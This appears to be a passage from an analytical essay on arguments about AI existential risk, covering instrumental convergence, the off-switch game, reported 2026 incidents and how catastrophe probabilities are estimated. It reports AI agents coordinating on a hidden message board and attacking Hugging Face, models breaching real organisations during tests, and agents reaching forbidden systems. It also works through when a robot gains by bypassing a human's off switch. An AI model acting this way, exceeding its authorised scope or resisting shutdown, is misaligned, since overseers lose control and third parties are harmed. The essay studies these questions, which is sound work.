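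The criticism of the inference is sound, but the GPT-4o example adds little to it. The answer shows that a model can state a moral rule, but not that it would follow the rule during a long, scored task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so even though they could presumably have explained why breaking into other people's computers is wrong.

Some philosophers doubt even the weaker claims. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Gallow, who imagined agents with randomly selected desires and asked what they would tend to choose. He found a bias towards keeping their desires and keeping their options open, but he would not give self-preservation "better than even odds". This usefully corrects the idea that almost any goal produces a will to survive. It applies less to the systems companies sell, because developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems to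 finish tasks, and a system usually has to be running to finish one.

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He proves, in an abstract model of decisions, that power in several senses is useful for most possible goals. But he also proves that it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goal. For example, whether a large sum of money or a large supply of processors gives more power may depend on the goal. The thesis is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. It is therefore a poor guide to how today's agents will behave, and the systems it would suit better don't exist yet. A sceptic can fairly complain that this makes the thesis hard to test in time.

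### Whether greater intelligence would bring better goals

Other critics accept that machines may become superintelligent but ask why they would keep a destructive goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

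Müller and Cannon think the premises of the standard argument are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. But a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that includes the ability to reconsider what it is doing. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who may decide that this battle is worth losing. Defenders of the standard argument imagine a Go-playing program that works out it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think that far beyond the board couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

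Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI system could consider changing its goal and decide against it. A system needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the goal it already has. To decide whether to protect ecosystems instead, a machine built only to make paperclips would work out which goal leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep the one it has. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changed its goal, and offer a huge number of paperclips if it did.

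Philosophers still dispute this step. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. Häggström's reply also depends on the machine having a single, fixed final goal. He doubts that people have one, and a model trained on human writing may not have one either. Müller and Cannon could therefore be right that such a system would sometimes revise its aims.

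But that would be reassuring only if the revised aims were good for people. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, though they don't advocate this. They also say highly capable AI without general intelligence could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly, and they end by warning that they may be wrong. Their paper is a reason to doubt one argument that AI poses an extinction risk, but not a reason for an insurer or a hospital to worry less about harm events.

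### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled shutdown as a small mathematical game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

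Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and -20 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which. (The numbers here are illustrations.) The robot's choices then have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2;
- switching itself off: 0;
- waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. If she presses the switch, the action would have been bad, so the robot loses nothing it was trying to achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

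Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and that the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten. Waiting yields an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while acting yields 10. The robot does better by bypassing her, even though its only aim is to serve her. The table shows the cases between these two, with the same payoffs and a human who wrongly presses the switch as often as she wrongly leaves it alone.

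| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human never errs | Waiting, if she errs one time in ten | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | -2 | 6 | 4.6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

At 60% confidence, the robot should wait even for someone who is wrong two times in five, but at 99% it should wait only for someone who is almost never wrong. Overconfidence is therefore enough to make a machine resist shutdown, which answers the claim that it would need a survival instinct. But a machine that is unsure what people want can have good reason to let them decide, so the opposite claim, that any capable machine with a goal must resist, is also wrong.

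The game doesn't show that existing systems are like the uncertain robot. Its main assumption is that the robot wants what is good for the human. If the robot had some other goal, and her decision gave it no information about how to reach that goal, waiting for her would never beat the better of its other two choices, acting at once or switching itself off. The game also has only one decision, and the robot loses nothing by asking and can learn the human's wishes only from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

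Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes getting the level of uncertainty right as a fine balance. A machine also shouldn't always obey the switch. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the child switch it off.

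### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

The first result also depends on the human knowing everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that even a robot that has the right goal and works with a rational human will sometimes act without giving her the chance to switch it off.

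In one example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code works on only one of the versions, with either equally likely, and only the assistant knows which. Running the right code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Running version 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer (-5), while running version 1.0 code on version 2.0 merely fails (-1).

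If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking, since little can go wrong, and asks only about the new code. No policy does better, so the best possible assistant sometimes acts without permission.

Giving the human more information doesn't reliably fix this. Garber and colleagues show that an assistant may defer less often when the human is better informed, although the pair's results never get worse. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision. That is realistic for file deletion, but much less so for an agent that has read ten thousand documents overnight and asks for approval at nine in the morning. A manager who approves what they can't check doesn't add the information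 that made waiting worthwhile.

### Checkpoints before and after superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the proposed checkpoints because a superintelligence would get past them. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, find unknown flaws in critical systems and leave copies of itself on other machines before anyone tried to switch it off.

Much of this reply follows from the definition. If superintelligence means being far better than people at nearly everything, that includes avoiding shutdown. The reply doesn't help with the systems that may come between today's agents and a superintelligence. People might well be able to stop those systems, and organisations will have to manage them first. The reply also includes the point that a superintelligence might become so embedded in power grids or finance that switching it off would cause widespread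 disruption, and this applies to weaker systems too. The managers of a bank that had moved all its payments to one supplier's agents would hesitate to switch them off, however limited the agents were.

Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build such a system is a more promising checkpoint, but stopping there requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate. New abilities often surprise developers. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where one of the paper's authors works, published a letter asking for a six-month pause, and no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues infer that the companies are unlikely to act responsibly when more is at stake.

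Events since then have weakened that inference. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted work on their most capable models, even though this put them at some disadvantage. But each company acted alone and mostly after something had gone wrong, so the pauses are better evidence that developers respond to failures than that they will agree to stop before one occurs.

### What happened in 2026

The best-documented failure is the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a swarm of its agents probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July, during a test of hacking ability. METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main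 motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they apparently did it as a step towards something else, as Omohundro's argument about drives predicts. This is hard to describe as the behaviour of a tool without goals, at least during the test. However, the finding concerns a score, not survival. Interest in one test's scorer would have no obvious use after the test, and about 500 of the agents didn't take part.

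On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Staff had misconfigured the tests, and a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. If the models thought the real organisations were part of the exercise, the episode is mainly evidence of poor containment, as LeCun would say, and only weak evidence of unintended aims, though the organisations were breached either way.

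The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had requested these attacks, and no real target was at risk because the tests were fully simulated. The institute had switched off OpenAI's protective filters for Astra, so the 29.2% figure isn't an estimate of what customers would see. It also counts completed attacks, so some of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to try.

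The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is thinner. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Together these cases are strong evidence that capable agents sometimes exceed their instructions, since they involve two developers and a government tester. They don't show that any system has a drive that persists from one task to the next, such as a wish to keep running. None caused irreversible harm or came near the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Most also happened in hacking tests, where the system's job was to break into something. An agent that handles insurance claims has had much less encouragement to behave this way.

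### How well correction has worked so far

The Hugging Face attack partly answers Schmidt's question about whether people would notice. People did notice, but Hugging Face, the victim, noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then moved to contain them, a week after the attack had ended.

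During that week, Hugging Face could defend and repair its systems, but it could not switch off the agents. The objection "We can always turn AIs off" does not specify who "we" are. A company can stop an agent it runs, and a supplier can stop one it hosts, but the target of an attack cannot stop the agents attacking it. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can switch off every copy.

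OpenAI has stopped individual failures but has not yet prevented similar ones. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models. The September failure was far less harmful than the July attack about ten weeks earlier, but it was of the same general kind and happened while OpenAI was looking for such failures.

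Gradual correction can still succeed under these conditions, but only if people can see failures and recover from them, and fixes arrive before systems become capable enough to make a failure permanent. The public cases of 2026 were visible, but they do not show that all failures are, because a failure that nobody noticed would not be among them. Testers could measure whether fixes are arriving fast enough. The UK institute could run the same simulation on each new model, with the filters off every time, and count attempts separately from successes. If attempts fell from one model to the next while skill rose, that would be good evidence for LeCun's view.

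## Testing the objection that the subject distracts from present harms

The distraction objection concerns priorities and motives, so it could be right even if all four links in the argument for existential risk hold. Critics often combine two forms of it. The first is that talk of extinction draws attention, money and legislation away from bias, fraud, surveillance and job loss. The second is that the warnings benefit the companies that issue them, by making their products seem powerful or by encouraging rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

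### What the critics say

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Gebru and her co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded, that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They accused the letter of ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products' output. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine.

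Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, put the moral point more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) later added data centres and AI weapons to the list of neglected harms. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

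These critics make the empirical claim that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, and the ethical claim that present harms should come first. Experiments can test only the empirical claim, and either claim can be true without the other. If a donor who would never have funded work on bias pays for alignment research, nothing has been diverted, but a critic can still say that the money should have helped people denied loans by a faulty algorithm. Diverting money from work on present harms could also be justified if the risk of extinction were large and the money reduced it.

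### Whether people stop worrying about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the most direct test. They conducted three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

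As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 of a point on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some will look significant by chance, so the verdicts allow for that.

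| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant (Study 2) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | -0.42, borderline (Study 2) | +0.11, not significant |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05), so it deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce it. The margin of error there was about 0.3 of a point either way, which is small enough to rule out a fall of 0.42 but not one of 0.1. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so an effect confined to Britain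 remains possible.

Overall, people worried more about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. Similarly, the AI researchers in the London survey named misuse and misinformation far more often than extinction.

The experiments can't show whether the subject distracts institutions. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a budget or a parliamentary timetable forces a choice. The control group also read no news. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about a biased benefits system, and the second subject would lose attention because it went unreported. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the result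 is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding and regulatory attention are diverted. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes herself claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Warnings about extinction may also hold less public attention than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, report that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. However, they published this in November 2025, ten months before the public alarm of September 2026.

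### Money and legislation

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves;
- it lets companies steer discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw anyone away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains this more simply, and probably explains the growth in worry too. Executives have long dominated policy in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. Companies also have to respond to present failures that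 damage their brands, as Google did in February 2024 when it took Gemini's image generator offline for producing biased and historically inaccurate pictures. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction may occur. They are persuasive about causes, since critics rarely show that talk of extinction produced the effects blamed on it. Their evidence about legislation is weaker, because a handful of bills from one state can't show what legislators would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. And the British government did give existential risk a prominent place at its 2023 AI Safety Summit.

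Grants to the critics' organisations are a more direct measure. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021, then $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, about three months after the extinction statement. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $0.57 million over five years to $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding. They came too early to show a slow decline, and they might have been larger without the competition.

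Legislators' attention may have moved since then. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), by the AI hype critics Hanna and Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist and another of Gebru's co-authors, discusses a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Losing some of Sanders's time would matter to critics who want politicians to concentrate on workers and inequality. But the panel doesn't show that he gave less time to anything else. Counting hearings, bills and enforcement staff for each kind of harm, before and after September 2026, would be a much better test. The lack of any new law from Congress by early December doesn't show whether attention moved, because a committee can spend a year on the wrong subject without passing anything.

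### Whether fixing human failings would be enough

Some critics think that dealing with present failings would also take care of the larger danger. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty, meaning ordinary limitations such as ignorance, carelessness, greed and a failure to cooperate. In outline:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty contributes, for example because someone trusts a system too much or uses it maliciously.
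2. Reducing the relevant frailties would therefore reduce the existential risk.
3. Society has good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The argument fits much of what went wrong in 2026, including the tests that Anthropic's staff misconfigured. A company that only uses AI can probably get most of the available protection from better training, supervision and security.

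But the conclusion doesn't follow. People may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which frailties matter. A hospital can teach its doctors to question an AI's diagnosis without learning anything about how a thousand agents might coordinate on a hidden message board. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the first premise. Several research groups could each work responsibly and publish results that become dangerous only in combination. A defender of the premise could call that a failure to cooperate, and so a frailty, but if every bad outcome counts as frailty, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

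People usually reduce their failings by learning from mistakes, but a takeover by a superintelligence might leave them no chance to learn. The argument is a good reason to fund ordinary safety work, but not to fund only that.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Gebru's accusation about motives has become more specific. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Musk, Altman and Amodei are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture". Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, uses the same phrase for nearly the opposite complaint, about costly compulsory rules.

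Gebru and Sacks can each cite company behaviour that fits their view. Gebru would expect the White House accord in September to be voluntary, as it was, and Sacks would expect the compulsory audits that Amodei included in his November proposals. But a chief executive who sincerely feared a catastrophe might also have supported both, so the choice of policies reveals little about motive.

The timing of the warnings has also raised suspicion. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Kinzinger, a former US congressman who takes the danger seriously, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown within days, and that Altman and Musk agreed within a day of his call. Kinzinger finds the sequence convenient but doesn't claim that anyone staged it. He also argues that Altman, by making dramatic predictions,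 was telling investors that they had to be part of the boom. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender likewise describes the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

As advertising, however, the warnings have serious drawbacks. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that they led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Kinzinger himself attributes much of the hostility to data centres to the industry's own predictions. According to Fortune (2026), Stuart Russell told an audience in New Delhi that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm", but that investors would immediately remove any who did so alone. If he is right, chief executives may have an incentive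 to talk about danger without acting on it.

A sincere warning can also be self-interested. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men building technology that ordinary people can't understand, and now seems to believe it. That could explain why someone would sincerely give a warning that is wrong.

Companies can also profit from playing down the risk. Nick Clegg made a version of the distraction argument as Meta's president of global affairs, when attention to speculative dangers could have led to stricter rules for the company. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that simply wanted to advertise danger would have had little reason to prevent such warnings.

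The companies' opponents also have interests. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), he says that the chief executives are sincere, although there are good reasons for cynicism about them. He may know them well enough to judge, but his institute's case is also stronger if they are sincere.

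| Speaker | Possible interest | Evidence that does not depend on the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI company that warns | Impressive products, favourable rules | Outside tests of its models; costs it accepts to reduce the danger |
| AI company that reassures | Sales, investment, fewer restrictions | Outside tests; incidents that victims report |
| Employee who resigns in protest | Book deals, podcast appearances, a job in campaigning | Documents; accounts from colleagues who stayed |
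| Safety organisation | Donations and influence that depend on concern | Experiments that other researchers can repeat |
| Critic focused on present harms | Grants and attention for that work | Measured harms; records of budgets and bills |

A person's interest in a claim is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it should not count as a refutation. A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, so regulators demand trial results, but they don't conclude from the profit that the vaccine fails. Without independent evidence, an interested party's claim is unsupported but not necessarily false. The same applies to the accusation of self-interest, since an accuser can have interests too.

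### Measures that serve both concerns

The two camps agree on more than their public arguments suggest. In 2023, an AI policy working group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention, according to VentureBeat. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, concentrates on how AI affects people now, but she says in Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation* that both kinds of risk often come from rushed decisions. She wants developers to have more time for safety testing.

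Compulsory incident reporting would help both camps. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* says security researchers claimed in September that OpenAI's agents had hit more than two dozen sites in raids the company had not acknowledged. The sites' owners need to know about such raids promptly, and people studying loss of control need the same records. A reporting system could also cover a welfare agency whose software wrongly stops payments, if the law defines an incident broadly enough.

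Limits on who can use a model's most dangerous abilities protect people from fraud today and could make mass-casualty attacks harder later. They address the critics' concerns less well, because they let the developer decide who gets access, and Gebru lists concentrated power among the harms. Her demand that companies disclose how they build their models could also conflict with security, since the details might help someone copy a dangerous system.

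Some spending can't address both present harms and existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which may reduce present harm but, on some accounts of how existential risk arises, do little about it. A bank that can afford one more specialist might have to choose between testing its lending model for discrimination and rehearsing how to shut down a swarm of AI agents. Unless it already gives agents wide access to its systems, it should probably test the lending model, because it is responsible for its lending decisions and can measure the improvement. A foundation choosing between alignment research and legal help for people harmed by algorithms has a harder choice, because the legal help will probably produce measurable results within a year and the research may not.

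## Judging a stated probability of catastrophe

A foundation choosing between funding alignment research and legal help will eventually ask how likely an AI catastrophe is, but the estimates it gets will be hard to check. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, we can check whether it rained on about ten of them. But an AI catastrophe by 2100 will either happen or not, and either outcome would be consistent with both a 10% estimate and a 1% estimate.

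### The case against using these numbers

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor published a detailed case against relying on such probabilities, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in AI as Normal Technology. They know of three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it: past cases, a tested theory and personal judgement. They argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

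Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group of similar drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. No comparable reference class exists for AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

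Scientists have a tested theory of asteroid impacts. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small ones and calculate how much dust a large one would raise. They have no such theory for AI. Several estimates of the computing power that AGI needs are based on a guess that it matches the human brain's, and they don't address loss of control.

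The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. A forecaster can earn trust with a good record, as some have in geopolitics, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this skill extends to forecasting AI catastrophe. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a statistical argument, comparing two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always states it, while the second never gives a figure below 1% and so exaggerates every rarer danger, some enormously. They calculate that showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

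Those totals are so large because of how they set up the comparison. The two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. A test made up entirely of rare events would work much faster. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the figures were probably too high, because if they were accurate, at least one event would happen 95% of the time. Such a test could in principle detect exaggeration of small risks, but nobody has 300 resolved questions that resemble an AI takeover, so their conclusion holds for this subject.

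Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are biased upwards. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Under one common scoring rule, the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens is infinite, so a high guess is safer than a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think people who want to restrict others must make the case for doing so.

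The essay's objection is narrower than its reputation might suggest. It opposes governments restricting people's freedom because of stated probabilities of catastrophe, since a government owes its citizens reasons they can examine. It accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. The objection applies to a regulator who bans openly published models because of a rough probability, but not to a hospital that uses one to set its contingency budget.

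### The case for stating them anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and then at Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied that everyone who argues about AI risk is already making a forecast, and that words are a worse way to state it than numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves refer to policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

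Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show that people interpret such numbers very differently, and say that 15% is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. But the example also supports stating a probability, because without the number nobody would have discovered that she and they meant such different things by "optimistic".

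Hickman's main argument is that stating a probability makes people accountable, because they put their reputation at stake and others can see when they change the figure. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

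That question was resolved within weeks, but nobody working today will have their forecast for 2100 scored. Long-range forecasts have to be judged indirectly, by the accuracy of the same person's shorter-range forecasts and by whether their statements are consistent with each other.

Other readers objected that ignorance doesn't justify a low number either. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know which policies would increase it. Their rule about who must make the case is a reasonable political principle, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is.

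People also make the opposite mistake. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a major eruption within 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high.

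### Multiplying steps

Part of the spread in published figures comes from multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps. With five steps, someone who gives each an 80% chance gets 33% overall, and someone who gives each 50% gets 3%. They would seem to disagree moderately about any single step, but their totals differ by a factor of ten.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when related steps are treated as unrelated. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a series of hurdles with a 50% chance at each. Trump won, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was to treat the hurdles as unrelated. A candidate who clears the early hurdles has strengths that will help with later ones. Similarly, if an AI system proved able to deceive its developers, the estimated chance that it could also gain power should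 rise.

A less obvious problem arises when people are unsure about each step. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, is about this problem. Bates, whose background is in health economics, asked 42 people in online communities concerned with AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's argument. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that, if someone builds AGI, it gets out of control and causes a catastrophe.

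Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and their geometric mean, an average that gives very high values less influence, was 1.6%.

A smaller example shows how the same answers can yield such different figures. Five steps each have either a 10% or a 90% chance, with no way to tell which. The average for each step is 50%, so the average chance that all five happen is again 3%. But 26 of the 32 equally likely combinations give an overall chance below 1%, because the chances are multiplied and a 90% at one step can't make up for a 10% at another. The one combination with 90% at every step gives an overall chance of 59% and accounts for more than half of the 3% average.

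For most decisions the average is still the figure to use, although Bates is right that it describes almost none of these possible worlds. If the probability of a danger is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, a precaution against it is worth as much as if the probability were about 5%, even though the geometric mean is 1%. Because Bates's method picks the answers for each step independently, the ordinary average of the 5,000 results has to stay close to 18.7%. The 1.6% describes the typical result, and Bates concedes that people could argue about whether it would make fair betting odds.

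The essay's advice holds despite this criticism. If the risk is probably small but might be very large, it is valuable to find out which. In Bates's data, the most useful thing to learn is whether people could contain a system that had begun to gain power. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave an average chance of 76% that such a system would disempower humanity, compared with 57% for the whole sample. On most other steps the two averages were close. But the sample was only 42 volunteers, some questions were ambiguous, and Bates stresses that the whole result depends on the risk being a chain of steps.

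### How the question affects the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 tournament provides striking evidence about elicitation, the way someone asks for a probability. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly in Britain and the United States, and titotal reproduces the passage about their answers. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

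The institute then asked people from the same sample again in a different form. It gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million. (titotal's commentary compares the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, but those are answers to different questions.)

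Neither set of answers is very trustworthy. Taken literally, the second makes the end of humanity this century fifty times less likely than the lightning death in the example. People mostly use percentages for things that might well happen, such as rain or an election win, and odds for lotteries, so each form suggests a different range of answers. The follow-up also changed both the form and the examples, so there is no way to tell from it which mattered more.

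It is less clear how much asking for odds instead of percentages affects specialists' answers. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one of its employees, speaking personally, guessed that the effect would be smaller for them, because experts mostly had settled views already and practised forecasters handle small probabilities more easily than the public does. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If odds lowered the experts' figure by a factor of only 1,000, a 3% chance of extinction by AI would become 3 in 100,000. The AI Impacts median of 5% also came from a survey that asked for percentages.

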